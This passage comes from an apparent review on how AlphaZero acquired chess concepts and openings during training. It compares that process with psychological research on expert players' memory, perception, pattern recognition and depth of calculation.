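McGrath and colleagues suggested a mechanism in the 2021 version. Early in training, the policy output spreads its probability across all legal moves, so the search spreads its simulations too and can't follow any line very far. It can still find forcing sequences because they are short. Positional advantages take longer lines to show up, so the network can't learn them until the policy output steers the search away from bad moves.

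To test the idea, Kramnik chose ten sharp openings, including the Najdorf Sicilian and the King's Indian, and ten quiet ones, including the Berlin defence and the Queen's Gambit Declined. All of them are balanced according to opening theory. Successive checkpoints played 100 games from each opening, or 1,000 per set, at about a second per move.

| Later version against earlier | Openings | Won | Drawn | Lost | Elo gain |
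|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 against 32,000 steps | Tactical | 82.3% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 365 |
| 64,000 against 32,000 steps | Positional | 76.6% | 22.2% | 1.2% | 343 |
| 128,000 against 64,000 steps | Tactical | 53.7% | 33.8% | 12.5% | 152 |
| 128,000 against 64,000 steps | Positional | 37.8% | 58.4% | 3.8% | 123 |

The gain was larger in the tactical openings both times, by 22 points and then by 29. If every game were independent, the standard error would be about 18 points for the first difference and 12 for the second, so chance could easily explain the first but probably not the second. But the games in each set came from only ten openings, and other openings might have given a different result.

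The draws are a bigger problem. Quiet openings tend to produce more of them, which brings the score closer to 50% and shrinks the apparent Elo gain. If we leave out the draws, the result reverses, and AlphaZero improved more in positional play. The 128,000-step version won 81% of the remaining games from the tactical openings and 91% from the positional ones. For the 64,000-step version, the figures are 95% and 98%.

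If tactics came first and positional play followed, the positional openings should have narrowed the gap in Elo in the later match, but it grew slightly. McGrath and colleagues called the results circumstantial evidence and noted that other explanations were possible, and the main text of the 2022 version omits the test. The test gives almost no support to the claim that tactics come first. Kramnik's impression may still be right, but it rests on his reading of the games.

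### How AlphaZero settled on its openings

AlphaZero's preferred first moves give a simpler record of its progress. For the first 25,000 training steps, the policy output gave White's twenty possible first moves roughly equal probabilities. The probabilities of moving the king's pawn two squares forward (1. e4) and the queen's pawn two squares forward (1. d4) then rose quickly. 1. e4 became an established choice within another 10,000 steps, or 1% of the training run.

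Over the same period, the combined probability of four popular Black replies to 1. e4 rose from 20% to about 80% by 60,000 steps. The initial 20% is what they would have if all twenty legal moves were equally likely. After 1. e4 e5, the policy output began to favour both 2. d4 and 2. Nf3 (bringing out a knight) but soon dropped 2. d4. From about 60,000 steps, preferences changed slowly, over hundreds of thousands of steps.

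McGrath and colleagues think AlphaZero had to learn the value of material before it could learn openings. Once the network values the pieces roughly correctly, it can detect the advantages that a sensible first move leads to, and the search begins to rank 1. e4 above a weak move like 1. f3. This explanation is consistent with AlphaZero's training loop, but the only evidence for it is that the network learned material first. Testing it directly would require slowing the learning of material and checking whether the openings also came later.

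The step numbers also depend on the training settings. Training began with a million positions from random games, which ran out within 250 steps. By step 25,000, AlphaZero had replaced its game-playing network 25 times, so running out of random games doesn't by itself explain why the openings appeared. But McGrath and colleagues expect that replacing the network more or less often would change when the openings appear. They used the settings that had produced the strongest program and did not study others, so they can't say whether events would happen in the same order under different settings.

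What they did repeat was the training itself, from different random starting points, known as seeds. The what-when-where plots from a second seed closely matched the first. Opening preferences agreed less well, and the clearest case is the Ruy Lopez, which begins 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5. Black has two main replies. One is 3…a6, a pawn move that attacks the bishop. The other is 3…Nf6, the Berlin defence, which players long considered slightly inferior. According to Doggers, it became popular at the top level only after Kramnik used it successfully against Garry Kasparov in their world championship match in 2000. After a million steps, four training runs gave these probabilities:

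| Training run | 3…Nf6 (Berlin) | 3…a6 | 3…Bc5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% | 0.7% |
| Run 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Run 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| Run 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% | 1.3% |

Two runs settled on each defence, and every run strongly preferred the one it chose. If the moves are about equally good, as many players now think, the results of games give little reason to switch. McGrath and colleagues note that the preference formed early. The training loop can reinforce an early preference, because the policy output directs the search towards a favoured move and is then trained on where the search went. A strong preference in one trained network is poor evidence that the move is better, and a single run could have wrongly suggested that self-play leads naturally to the Berlin.

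### Comparison with the history of chess

To compare AlphaZero with human history, McGrath and colleagues measured how varied the first moves were, using entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is move i's share of games, or its policy probability. If White always plays the same move, the entropy is 0 bits. Two equally common moves give 1 bit, and twenty give log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. Raising 2 to the power of H converts the entropy back into a number of equally common moves.

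AlphaZero began training by playing all twenty possible first moves about equally often, an entropy of 4.32 bits. After a million training steps, the entropy had fallen to between 2.76 and 3.02 bits, depending on the seed, which is equivalent to seven or eight equally popular moves. In recorded human games, the entropy of the first move rose from 0.33 bits between 1400 and 1800 to 1.87 bits at the end of the twentieth century, or from the equivalent of 1.3 moves to 3.7. Early players opened almost exclusively with 1. e4, and later generations added 1. d4, 1. c4 and 1. Nf3.

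The two figures measure different things, although McGrath and colleagues describe them as two different paths to mastery. AlphaZero's curve begins with a player who knows nothing, whereas the people in the early records already knew how to play. The human record also has only 135 games from before 1800, compared with roughly 10,000 for each decade of the twentieth century. The final levels are hard to compare too, because AlphaZero's training deliberately adds randomness to its early moves, which leaves some probability on even the worst first move.

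The human figure also combines many players, whereas AlphaZero's describes one. If half of the human players always open with 1. e4 and the other half always with 1. d4, the record has 1 bit of entropy even though no player ever varies. Chess as a whole can therefore become more varied while each player becomes less so.

The idea that individual learning repeats the history of chess is much older than AlphaZero. Exeter Chess Club quotes the grandmaster Richard Réti, who thought that individual players develop much as the game had, only faster. New in Chess, introducing *On the Origin of Good Moves* by Willy Hendriks, calls this a popular idea and names the former champions Max Euwe and Kasparov among the instructors who recommend studying chess history for that reason. Hendriks disputes the conventional stages. According to a review of the book, he found that Adolf Anderssen often outplayed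 Paul Morphy positionally and then lost to a tactic, although Morphy is known as a founder of modern positional chess. Hendriks also believes that today's players are much stronger tactically than their predecessors. If he is right, chess did not simply progress from tactics to positional play, so there is no agreed human sequence for AlphaZero to repeat.

Nenad Tomašev, another co-author, told Doggers that he had wondered whether chess theory would develop the same way if history started again. That experiment is impossible with people, but researchers can run a version of it by retraining AlphaZero. So far, the retrained networks have learned concepts in broadly the same order but have differed in some openings.

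### Coaching order and individual learners

Coaches generally teach material and tactics first, as in the Steps Method, a Dutch course in six stages. Delancey UK Schools Chess Challenge's *Step 3 Workgroup Information* (2020) covers seventeen topics for the third stage, almost all on winning material and giving checkmate, which it calls the most essential skills to build early. According to New in Chess' *Learning Chess Workbook Step 5*, tactics receive less attention by the fifth stage but still play the main part, and few pupils get that far.

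A chess syllabus that teaches tactics before strategy resembles AlphaZero's early focus on material, but it records what teachers think is useful and teachable. It can't show what people would learn first without one, because pupils who practise tactics for years before studying strategy will learn tactics first. AlphaZero trained without a syllabus, so the closest human comparison would be with how individuals improve over time.

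The data on individual players concern openings and ratings more than concepts. Chowdhary, Iacopini and Battiston (2023), in *Quantifying human performance in chess*, analysed 123 million games by almost a million players on Lichess. They calculated the entropy of each player's first moves as White and found that beginners varied more than experts. They also compared the first, second and third thousand games of players who had played at least 3,000, and found that variety in both the first move and the choice of opening fell over time.

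Individual players therefore narrow their first moves as AlphaZero does, even though first moves across all recorded human games have become more varied over time. AlphaZero and people may differ here largely because AlphaZero is a single player and the historical record covers a population. However, experts met more variations within their main openings than beginners did, which Chowdhary and colleagues interpret as deeper knowledge. People who play 3,000 games online are also an unusual group, and they may settle on favourite openings out of habit rather than because they have learned which moves are good.

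Ratings measure how fast players improve but not what they learn. *Investigating experiential effects in online chess using a hierarchical Bayesian analysis* shows that individual Lichess ratings can change a lot at first and less after several hundred games. This resembles AlphaZero's rapid start and slow refinement, but every new account begins at 1500, so some of the early change is the rating adjusting to the player's existing level.

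Another approach uses networks that imitate weaker and stronger players to compare those players at a single point in time. *Playing Dumb* (2026) compares 172 yes/no concepts inside a chess network across skill settings. Seventeen are tactical patterns and 23 concern positional structure, following McGrath and colleagues' list, and most of the rest record which squares each side controls. Such comparisons could show whether tactical concepts differ more between low and high settings than positional ones do. However, they would describe a network's imitation of different people rather than one person learning, and these concepts leave out planning over several moves.

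Horgan and Morgan observed in *Chess and Education* that young children can compete with adults on even terms. Children evidently don't need adult powers of reasoning to play well, but this doesn't show which concepts they learn first. A study that matched McGrath and colleagues' design would test the same beginners every few months on material, king safety, tactics and pawn structure, and record how each had been taught.

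## Memory and eye-movement experiments on expert players

Researchers can record every activation in a chess network, but psychologists have to infer from behaviour what a master perceives. Since the 1940s they have tested how much of a position players remember after seeing it for a few seconds, timed players' pauses as they rebuild it, and tracked their eyes.

### Recall after a few seconds

De Groot's think-aloud study found little difference in how far grandmasters and weaker players searched. His memory test showed a much clearer difference. He showed players a position from an unfamiliar master game for 2 to 15 seconds, then removed it and asked them to rebuild it on another board. Gobet (1998), in *Expert Memory*, reports that de Groot's grandmaster placed 93% of the pieces correctly after 2 to 5 seconds, while his weakest subject, a strong club player, barely reached 50%.

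Part of any such score is guesswork. De Groot calculated that a player could get about 44% right by setting up a typical master position, because many pieces stand on the same squares in game after game. He later concluded that the masters' lead depended on recognising particular formations and could not be explained by this general knowledge.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated an earlier recall test with one master, one strong club player and one beginner. Each saw a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it with no time limit. In middlegame positions with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. In endgames with 12 to 15 pieces, they placed about 8, 7 and 4. Chase and Simon also scattered the pieces from real positions at random. On these boards, all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real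 positions, and the master's lead disappeared, so the master evidently did not have a better memory in general.

He also did not rely on remembering whole games. In a follow-up test with nine positions from published puzzles, he recognised four of the games within a second but recalled those positions only slightly better than the other five (83% against 79%).

### How pauses and glances mark a chunk

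People can hold only a handful of separate items in short-term memory, so a player who recalls 16 pieces has probably stored them as chunks. Chase and Simon added a copying task to find where one chunk ends and the next begins. The player rebuilt a position on one board while the original stayed in view on another, and a video camera recorded every glance back at the original.

Chase and Simon assumed that a player copying a position from another board takes in one chunk per glance. Pieces placed after the same glance usually followed one another within two seconds, while pieces separated by a new glance were about three seconds apart on average. In the recall task, they therefore treated any pause longer than two seconds as a boundary between chunks. If a player puts down a king and three pawns in quick succession, stops for four seconds and then quickly places two rooks, this counts as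 a chunk of four pieces and a chunk of two.

To check the method, they noted whether successive pieces attacked or defended each other, stood on adjacent squares, or shared a colour or type. Two pieces chosen at random from a position have none of these relations 32% of the time. The figure was 3% for pieces placed after the same glance and 20% for pieces separated by a glance. The recall task gave similar figures of 3% for short pauses and 26% for long ones. Most of the master's chunks were familiar formations, such as pawn chains, castled kings with their pawns, and connected rooks.

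However, the beginner's chunks had much the same pattern of relations as the master's, which makes it doubtful that the pattern reflects chess knowledge. *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill* (Gong, Ericsson and Moxley, 2015) tested this by comparing 25 rated players with 25 people who could not correctly describe how a knight or a pawn moves. Each participant tried to recall the same position several times. The researchers counted pieces as a chunk if the participant placed them consecutively on both of the first two attempts, rather than using pauses to identify chunks.

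Successive pieces within a chunk had an average of 2.81 relations for the players and 2.66 for the non-players, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even non-players can see that two pieces are both white or stand side by side. When Gong and colleagues counted only attack and defence relations, the players had about twice as many, 0.47 against 0.23. The players also recalled larger chunks from game positions. Their largest chunk averaged 4.6 pieces, compared with 2.6 for non-players, and its size correlated with rating at 0.60 after controlling for age. Among the players, neither the number of chunks nor the share of attack and defence relations reliably correlated with rating. Because none of the players was a master, these results are better evidence about the difference between weak and strong club players than about top players.

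### A larger test

The 1973 results also didn't fully match Chase and Simon's prediction that players of all levels would recall about the same number of chunks, with the master's being larger. The master's chunks were larger, but he also recalled more of them, 7.7 per middlegame position compared with 5.3 for the beginner. He was out of practice, and because he picked up several pieces at a time, his hand size may have limited the size of his chunks.

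Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Expert Chess Memory*, repeated both tasks on a computer with 26 players, who had to select each piece separately with a mouse. After five seconds' viewing, they recalled these shares of the pieces:

| Players | Average rating | Game positions | Random positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 masters | 2453 | 92.0% | 19.0% |
| 9 players just below master level | 2148 | 57.1% | 13.8% |
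| 12 strong club players | 1869 | 32.2% | 12.4% |

The new data supported the two-second boundary. After correction for mouse-movement time, about 80% of the intervals within a glance were shorter than two seconds, compared with 1% of those between glances. But the masters' largest chunks averaged 16.8 pieces, while the largest chunk of Chase and Simon's master was typically 5. Some masters rebuilt a whole position as a single chunk. Masters and club players differed by less than one in the number of chunks they recalled, which fits the original expectation better than the 1973 data did.

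In the copying task, the masters also needed to look at game positions less than the club players did. They studied a position for 29 seconds in total, over two or three looks, while the club players needed 77 seconds and seven looks. On random boards, even the masters took 97 seconds.

The change of equipment complicates the comparison of chunk sizes, since players place pieces at a different rhythm with a mouse than with a handful of wooden pieces. *Chunks in expert memory* therefore tested the same players on both a physical board and a screen, and reported that in most cases the players put back no more than three chunks in the recall task.

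### From chunks to templates

Chase and Simon proposed that masters keep these chunks in long-term memory, an explanation known as chunking theory. In Gobet's description, the player finds the right chunk by passing the board through a branching series of simple tests, called a discrimination net. The first test might check for a white king on g1, and the next for a pawn on g2. Each test takes about a hundredth of a second, so recognition is fast, but learning a new chunk takes about eight seconds. Short-term memory holds only a pointer to each recognised chunk. Five pointers to chunks of four or five pieces are enough to rebuild most of a middlegame position.

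In the theory, a chunk suggests a move by serving as the "if" part of a rule whose "then" part is an action. An isolated enemy pawn, for example, may prompt a player to put a knight on the square in front of it. When the player imagines that move, they may recognize patterns in the new position that suggest further moves. Recognition therefore supplies the first idea and guides each later step of calculation.

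The British psychologist Dennis Holding objected that most of the chunks were pawn formations, which suggest few moves, and that they were too small to be useful. Gobet and Simon replied that pawn structures tell a player where the other pieces belong, and that players often mention them when thinking aloud. They partly accepted the point about size, and their own experiment had found much larger chunks.

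Holding also disputed the number of chunks a master needs. Simon and a colleague had estimated 10,000 to 100,000, based on a program they wrote that recalled positions better than a strong club player but worse than a master. Holding thought 2,500 might be enough if players could recognise the same pattern anywhere on the board. But recall got worse when researchers shifted the pieces by a few squares or showed players a mirror image, so location does seem to matter. Estimates still vary widely, and all of them depend on assumptions about how players store patterns.

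Other experiments exposed a more serious weakness in chunking theory. Masters still remembered a position well after doing a task designed to clear their short-term memory, and they could recall several boards shown one after another. At eight seconds per chunk, they would not have had time to store all this in long-term memory. Gobet and Simon proposed template theory to explain these results. In this theory, when a player sees a chunk often, it grows into a template with a fixed core and slots for details that vary. Templates take long practice to build, but a player can then fill a slot in about a quarter of a second.

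Gobet and Simon's *Five Seconds or Sixty?* gives an example from CHREST, the computer program that implements template theory. One template has a fixed core of 13 pieces, including White's pawns on c4 and e4 and Black's bishop on g7. When shown a position of this type, the program filled five slots with further pieces, including a white king on g1 and a white rook on e1, so the template accounted for 18 pieces in total. Templates can also be linked to plans and typical moves, so a player who recognises the type of position may also know what to do in it.

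Gobet and Simon tested template theory by showing positions to 20 players for 1 to 60 seconds. After one second, masters recalled game positions about as well as players just below master level did after ten, and nearly as well as strong club players did after thirty. Masters came close to their maximum recall after about three seconds. Template theory predicts this pattern, since a master who recognises the template can recall most of the board at once and only has to fill in the slots. The simulation matched the human results closely, which shows that the proposed mechanism is sufficient to produce them, but not that people's memories work the same way.

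### What survives on a random board

The masters keep a small advantage on random boards. In Gobet and Simon's table, the masters' lead over the club players falls from 60 percentage points to 7, or from about 15 pieces to fewer than 2. The remaining difference was too small to be statistically reliable in that experiment, but Gobet and Simon found it repeatedly when they reviewed other studies. It also grows when players have longer to look at the board.

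CHREST produces the same small advantage for stronger players on random boards. These boards still contain a few familiar groups of two or three pieces by chance, and a player who knows more patterns will recognise more of them. Templates almost never match a random board, so most of the advantage disappears. An alternative theory, that masters attach each piece to a ready-made mental map of the 64 squares, predicts that they would recall random boards much better than they do.

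Bartlett, Boggan and Krawczyk (2013), in *Expertise and processing distorted structure in chess*, used a task that required less memory. Eleven grandmasters and international masters and eleven weaker players, six of them novices, saw a series of boards for two seconds each and pressed a button when one repeated. On normal boards the masters were right 98% of the time and the weaker players 84%. On scrambled boards the figures were 89% and 86%, which did not differ significantly.

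The masters said they kept track of about 21 pieces on normal boards and 10 on scrambled ones. Bartlett and colleagues think masters deliberately search scrambled boards for structure that they would recognise automatically in a normal position. They base this view partly on brain activity. The task can't measure how much players remember, because they can tell that a board isn't a repeat by noticing a single changed piece.

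Masters' recall falls by 73 percentage points on random boards, while the accuracy of Lomasov and colleagues' probes falls far less on Chess960 positions. But Chess960 positions are less unfamiliar than random boards, because many familiar formations reappear as the game goes on. A fairer comparison would test people and networks on the same boards.

### Masters outside their own openings

Failure on random boards may reveal little about real play because the boards are so unnatural. Merim Bilalić and colleagues took familiar patterns away more subtly, by testing players' recall and problem-solving on positions from openings they specialised in and openings they didn't play. Chassy and Gobet (2011), in *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, report that players did better in their own openings by about one standard deviation of skill, or 200 rating points, so a grandmaster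 performed like a master outside them.

This is strong evidence that expertise depends on specific knowledge, because each player has the same general ability and powers of calculation in both conditions. The kind of knowledge responsible is less clear. Chassy and Gobet compared 76,562 games from 2008 with a database of known opening moves to see how long players of different strengths followed it. They estimate that masters have memorised about 100,000 opening moves. Specialists may therefore know the recommended move in a position, or a plan that usually follows, as well as the arrangement of the pieces.

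### Where experts look

If experts perceive groups of pieces, they should take in more of the board at a glance and have less need to look at each piece. *Deep learning investigation for chess player attention prediction* (Le Louedec, Guntz and colleagues, 2019) summarises earlier experiments that found both. When experts looked at structured positions, they had a larger visual span, the area around the point of gaze from which a person picks up information. They also looked at empty squares more often than intermediate players did.

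*Expertise-dependent visuocognitive performance of chess players in mating tasks* (Küchelmann, Velentzas and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments. In one, 12 experts and 12 intermediate players looked for the best move in five positions. The experts' first five fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) fell on empty squares more often than the intermediate players' did. In the other, which used virtual reality, experts spent 55% of their viewing time on empty squares, only about eight percentage points more than novices, who spent 53% of theirs on pieces.

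Küchelmann and colleagues had novices, intermediates and experts solve eleven puzzles on a real board while wearing eye-tracking glasses. The puzzles ranged from mate in one to mate in six. Experts made fewer fixations overall but looked more at the squares that mattered for the mate and at the empty squares between pieces.

Fixations between pieces fit the idea that an expert looks at the middle of a chunk and sees its pieces with peripheral vision. A simpler explanation is that a player calculating a mate looks at empty squares because pieces move to them and attack across them. Chase and Simon had already noted that eye movements show where a player is looking but not which pieces the player perceives.

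Reaction times provide evidence that is harder to explain by calculation. In *Expertise-dependent perceptual performance in chess tasks with varying complexity*, Küchelmann, Velentzas and colleagues (2022) showed players 4×4 boards and asked whether the king was in checkmate or merely in check. When the answer was checkmate and the board followed a brief image of another checkmate, experts took 0.79 seconds on average, intermediates 1.25 and novices 1.76. Experts were 97% accurate and novices 85%. In a simpler task, detecting check, experts answered about 0.06 seconds faster when the brief image also showed a check. The image lasted a tenth of a second, which the researchers intended to be too short for players to notice. They attribute the effect to stored patterns of check and mate.

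*Expertise and the representation of space* (Connors and Campitelli, 2014) discusses an analysis of more than 175,000 online games. Novices were more likely than experts to move near the previous move and to move the same piece twice in a row, so their attention may have stayed on one part of the board. The differences were small, but they appeared even in games where each player had only three minutes.

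### When a familiar pattern hides a better move

Recognizing a familiar solution quickly can keep a player from finding a better one. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from the German word for a mental set. Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Gobet studied it in 2008 with positions that White could win in two ways. White could play a less familiar mate in three or a well-known five-move sequence ending in smothered mate, in which a knight checkmates a king hemmed in by its own pieces.

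Many strong players found the familiar smothered mate but missed a shorter mate in three. Players of the same strength found the mate in three much more easily when a small change to the position ruled out the smothered mate, so the shorter solution was not too hard for them. The presence of the familiar solution lowered experts' performance to about the level of players rated 600 points, or three standard deviations, below them. The strongest players were the least affected.

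Eye tracking suggested how a familiar solution can keep players from finding a better one. After finding the familiar solution, players said they were looking for a better one, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the first. They mistakenly believed they had searched the whole position.

### Is recall only a by-product of skill?

Good players may remember positions well because they have spent years looking at them, even if that memory doesn't help them choose moves. Gong and colleagues' correlation between chunk size and rating can't rule this out. Memory for positions can also improve with little playing experience, so good recall alone evidently doesn't make someone a master. Gobet and Jackson (2001, *In Search of Templates*) trained two people who knew almost nothing about chess to memorise positions over fifteen sessions. Their recall improved and their chunks grew,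 following the curve that template theory predicts.

The experiments on openings and on the Einstellung effect are the best reply to this objection. Bilalić and colleagues found that players recalled less and solved problems less well when the positions came from outside their own openings. In the Einstellung experiments, a familiar mate could stop a player from seeing a shorter one, which should not happen if recognition played no part in choosing moves. Both results suggest that something recognised early in a position affects what the player considers next, but neither shows that the chunks measured in recall tasks are the patterns that guide play.

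### Piece locations or meaning?

Researchers also disagree about what the patterns contain. In chunking theory, a chunk records particular pieces on particular squares. Alexandre Linhares and colleagues argue that experts mainly encode abstract relations, such as an attack on the king or a piece tied to defending another, which positions that look quite different can share. Gong and colleagues describe the exchange that followed. Linhares and a co-author found that stronger players were better at matching positions by their abstract similarities. Bilalić and Gobet objected that the players had been told to look for such similarities. Linhares and his co-author replied that novices could not match the positions even with the instructions.

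The answer shows that experts can use abstract relations, but not that they do so when they glance at a board. Other evidence suggests that meaning matters then too. Chassy and Gobet report that a verbal description of a position improved recall when players heard it before seeing the board, but not when they heard it afterwards, which suggests that the description changed how they took in the position. Gobet and Simon report that when a researcher let players ask questions about a position they could not see, novices asked where single pieces stood, while experts asked about plans, evaluations and how the game had developed.

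According to the Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power*, psychologists David Lane and Yu-Hsuan Chang argue that strategic knowledge explains part of experts' recall that familiar patterns do not. Template theory can accommodate this, because templates are linked to plans and concepts. But the more a template can contain, the harder the theory is to test. The stricter claim, that experts mostly recall specific pieces on specific squares, is easier to test. The mirror-image experiments support it only in part, because they show that location matters but do not show that players store only location.

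Chess players seem to develop some abstract knowledge by the intermediate level. In *Expertise-dependent mental representation in chess*, Küchelmann, Velentzas and colleagues (2026) asked 51 players to compare 15 diagrams, two at a time, and judge whether they contained the same tactical motif. Experts put forks, pins, skewers and trapped bishops in separate groups. Intermediate players did the same, except that they gave pawn forks their own group, while novices mostly mixed the motifs. The similarity between experts' and intermediates' groupings was 0.837, above the significance threshold of 0.683, while the similarity between experts' and novices' was 0.575.

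Knowing the basic motifs therefore separates club players from beginners much better than it separates stronger players from one another. As in Linhares's experiment, the instructions told players to look for the motif. To learn what players notice unprompted, researchers could ask them to sort the same diagrams however seems natural.

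## How far expert players calculate ahead

A familiar pattern may suggest a good move, but the player still has to check that the move works. Psychologists disagree about how much of this checking masters do. The claim that masters search hardly more than weaker players goes back to de Groot's think-aloud study.

### De Groot's protocols

De Groot published his study in Dutch in 1946. Küchelmann and colleagues list 22 players in it: six grandmasters, four players of the next rank, two women's champions of the Netherlands and ten club players. Each studied a position as if in a tournament game and said aloud whatever came to mind, while de Groot took notes. A researcher can use such a record, called a protocol, to count the positions and candidate moves (those playable immediately) that a player mentions, and to measure the length of each line in plies.

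Gobet (1998), in *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, reports results for the position de Groot used most. Five grandmasters mentioned an average of 35 positions, and their longest lines averaged 6.8 plies. For five experts rated about 400 points lower, the averages were 31 positions and 6.6 plies. The grandmasters still chose much better moves, averaging 4.8 on Gobet's scale from 0 (a losing move) to 5 (a winning one), compared with 2.6 for the experts. They also decided faster, taking 9.6 minutes compared with 12.8. De Groot concluded that the difference lay mainly in perception. In his view, the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

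The study had five players in each group, so it could easily have missed a real difference. The number of positions varied so much from player to player that the data are compatible with a true gap of about 30 positions in either direction.

Gobet gave the same position to 48 Swiss players, twelve at each of four levels, and allowed them up to half an hour.

| Average rating | Positions mentioned | Average depth (plies) | Longest line (plies) | Candidate moves | Move quality |
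|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2317 | 58.0 | 5.0 | 9.1 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 2101 | 58.3 | 4.6 | 8.9 | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| 1903 | 56.8 | 3.7 | 9.0 | 6.5 | 2.3 |
| 1699 | 33.9 | 2.9 | 6.1 | 4.8 | 2.5 |

Average search depth increased by about 0.6 of a ply for every 200 rating points, but neither the number of positions nor the longest line differed reliably between the groups. The masters also searched more narrowly, mentioning about 18 positions for each candidate move, twice as many as the players rated around 1900. Accounts based on recognition predict this narrower search, and accounts based on calculation predict the greater depth, so the results partly support both.

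The position may have hidden a larger difference. A player who knew enough to judge the resulting positions could solve it by looking at most nine plies ahead, so masters had little reason to go further. The longest line in the experiment, 23 plies, came from a player in the 1903 group. Gobet suggests that he couldn't evaluate the positions along the way and had to continue until he reached a simple endgame, which would mean that better judgement can shorten a search.

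Ratings explained 29% of the variation in move quality, and still explained 18% after Gobet controlled for the number of positions and the depth of search. Stronger players therefore had some advantage beyond the amount they searched. That advantage could be recognition, but it could also be more accurate calculation, because positions are counted the same way whether a line is correct or full of mistakes.

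### Progressive deepening

De Groot's players followed a line for a few moves, went back to the position on the board, and later took the same line further or tried a different branch. De Groot called this progressive deepening. The players rarely examined each candidate move only once and then compared the results.

Gobet prints the protocol of a player rated 2001 who thought for 13 minutes. After about four and a half minutes, the player mentioned the pawn move b4 as a useful idea but didn't consider any reply. He then looked at other moves, including queen to d2. He first imagined White carrying out a plan after the queen move, skipping some of Black's turns. He immediately went back, gave Black a sensible rook move, followed the line for nine plies and found that Black got play on the queenside. Finally he returned to b4, also followed it for nine plies, and played it. He had considered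 eight candidate moves and 52 positions, but b4 scored only 1 out of 5.

Textbook minimax searches every line to the same depth. The player in Gobet's example considered one or two replies in most positions, searched some lines more deeply than others, and used what he learned from one line to decide where to look next. Many engines also deepen their search in stages, but each stage covers every move that pruning has not ruled out. Human players usually share minimax's central assumption that the opponent will make the best reply, but they apply it to very few lines.

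Masters in the Swiss study examined their most-studied candidate move 5.2 times in a row on average, compared with 2.3 times for the lowest-rated group. Players rated around 1900 more often left a move and came back to it later. Returning to a move lets a player check an earlier judgement and avoids having to hold a whole tree of lines in memory.

### Holding's case for search

Holding criticised chunking theory on several grounds and also thought de Groot's study was too small to reveal differences in search. In his own theory, SEEK (search, evaluation and knowledge), strong players look further ahead, judge the resulting positions better, and rely on general knowledge of chess more than on thousands of specific patterns.

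Holding's main evidence included an experiment by Neil Charness, who found that average search depth increased by about half a ply per 200 rating points among players rated between 1284 and 2004. It also included a study Holding ran with Robert Reynolds using random positions. Stronger players remembered these positions no better than weaker players did after seeing them for a few seconds, but they searched more effectively for the best move. This is good evidence that skill involves more than recognising the position on the board.

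In *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, Gobet and Simon (1998) replied that Holding had misread the recognition theory. In that theory, recognition guides calculation at every step, so even a random position may lead to familiar patterns after a few moves. They added that Holding's SEEK theory doesn't explain how a master finds a sensible goal within seconds. Their point about recognition during calculation is fair, but it makes the two theories harder to tell apart, because deeper search is no longer evidence against the recognition theory.

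Gobet tried to make the combined theory more precise with a computer model called SEARCH, which he describes in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*. Stored patterns deepen the model's search by suggesting moves automatically, but they also shorten it by supplying evaluations that make further search unnecessary. In simulations, average search depth increases with skill as a power function. When the model has 150,000 chunks, roughly a grandmaster's store, templates suggest 62% of the moves, chunks 23% and general rules 15%. These percentages describe the program, and nobody has measured the equivalent in people.

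The theory also allows for less search among the strongest players. Pertti Saariluoma gave players ten minutes for tactical positions and found that those rated around 2200 searched most, covering 52 positions to an average depth of 5.1 moves. An international master and a grandmaster covered 23 positions, to a depth of 3.6 moves. Gobet suggests that players learn which moves suit a pattern before they learn to evaluate it, so search first grows and then shrinks. This is plausible, but because the theory allows masters to search more, less or about the same, search data can't test it without an independent measure of their evaluation knowledge.

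### Harder positions

Campitelli and Gobet (2004) chose positions that required more calculation and found a much larger effect of skill. They asked a grandmaster, an international master, an expert and a club player to think aloud for up to 30 minutes about each starting position. The grandmaster mentioned an average of 370 positions per starting position and the international master 405, compared with 153 for the expert and 88 for the club player. The grandmaster searched to an average depth of 13.8 plies and the club player to 2.8. Much of this search was progressive deepening, in which players return to the same line and search it further. Without repeats, the grandmaster's count falls to 182 and the club player's to 59.

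Four players are too few to establish how depth increases with rating, and the researchers had told them that two of the three positions had a single solution. But the results show that strong players can search far more than de Groot's figures suggested. The third position came from de Groot's own study, and the grandmaster searched extensively there too, mentioning 310 positions. Euwe had mentioned 25, but he had stopped after seven minutes, whereas the later grandmaster used the full half hour. A low count may therefore show that a player was satisfied early rather than unable to continue.

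*Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* (Campitelli, Labollita and Bilalić, 2025) attributes de Groot's result mainly to his use of a single, fairly simple position. It cites later work in which better players searched deeper, including one grandmaster who looked up to 40 plies ahead.

Search speed differs too. Connors, Burns and Campitelli (2011), in *Expertise in complex decision making*, tested 22 players on two positions. Grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the two weaker groups, and all of them searched much faster than players in earlier studies. Connors and colleagues still thought their findings supported de Groot's overall conclusions. Faster search complicates the next kind of evidence, which depends on the assumption that players with little time have to rely on recognition.

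### Playing with less time

If masters owe their strength mainly to calculation, they should play much worse when they have to move quickly. Gobet and Simon tested this with Garry Kasparov's matches against national teams, in which he played four to eight opponents at once. Against six opponents, a player who normally has three minutes per move has about half a minute per board. In an enlarged set of these matches, Kasparov's median performance corresponded to a rating of 2682, while his tournament rating was above 2700. Gobet and Simon considered the loss small and concluded that recognition contributed more than search.

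Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst objected that the original report gave no information about how much the player's results varied. Gobet later reported that the middle half of the performances spanned about 200 rating points. The median is therefore a rough estimate, and it comes from one exceptional player. Half a minute also leaves time for some calculation, especially for someone who searches quickly.

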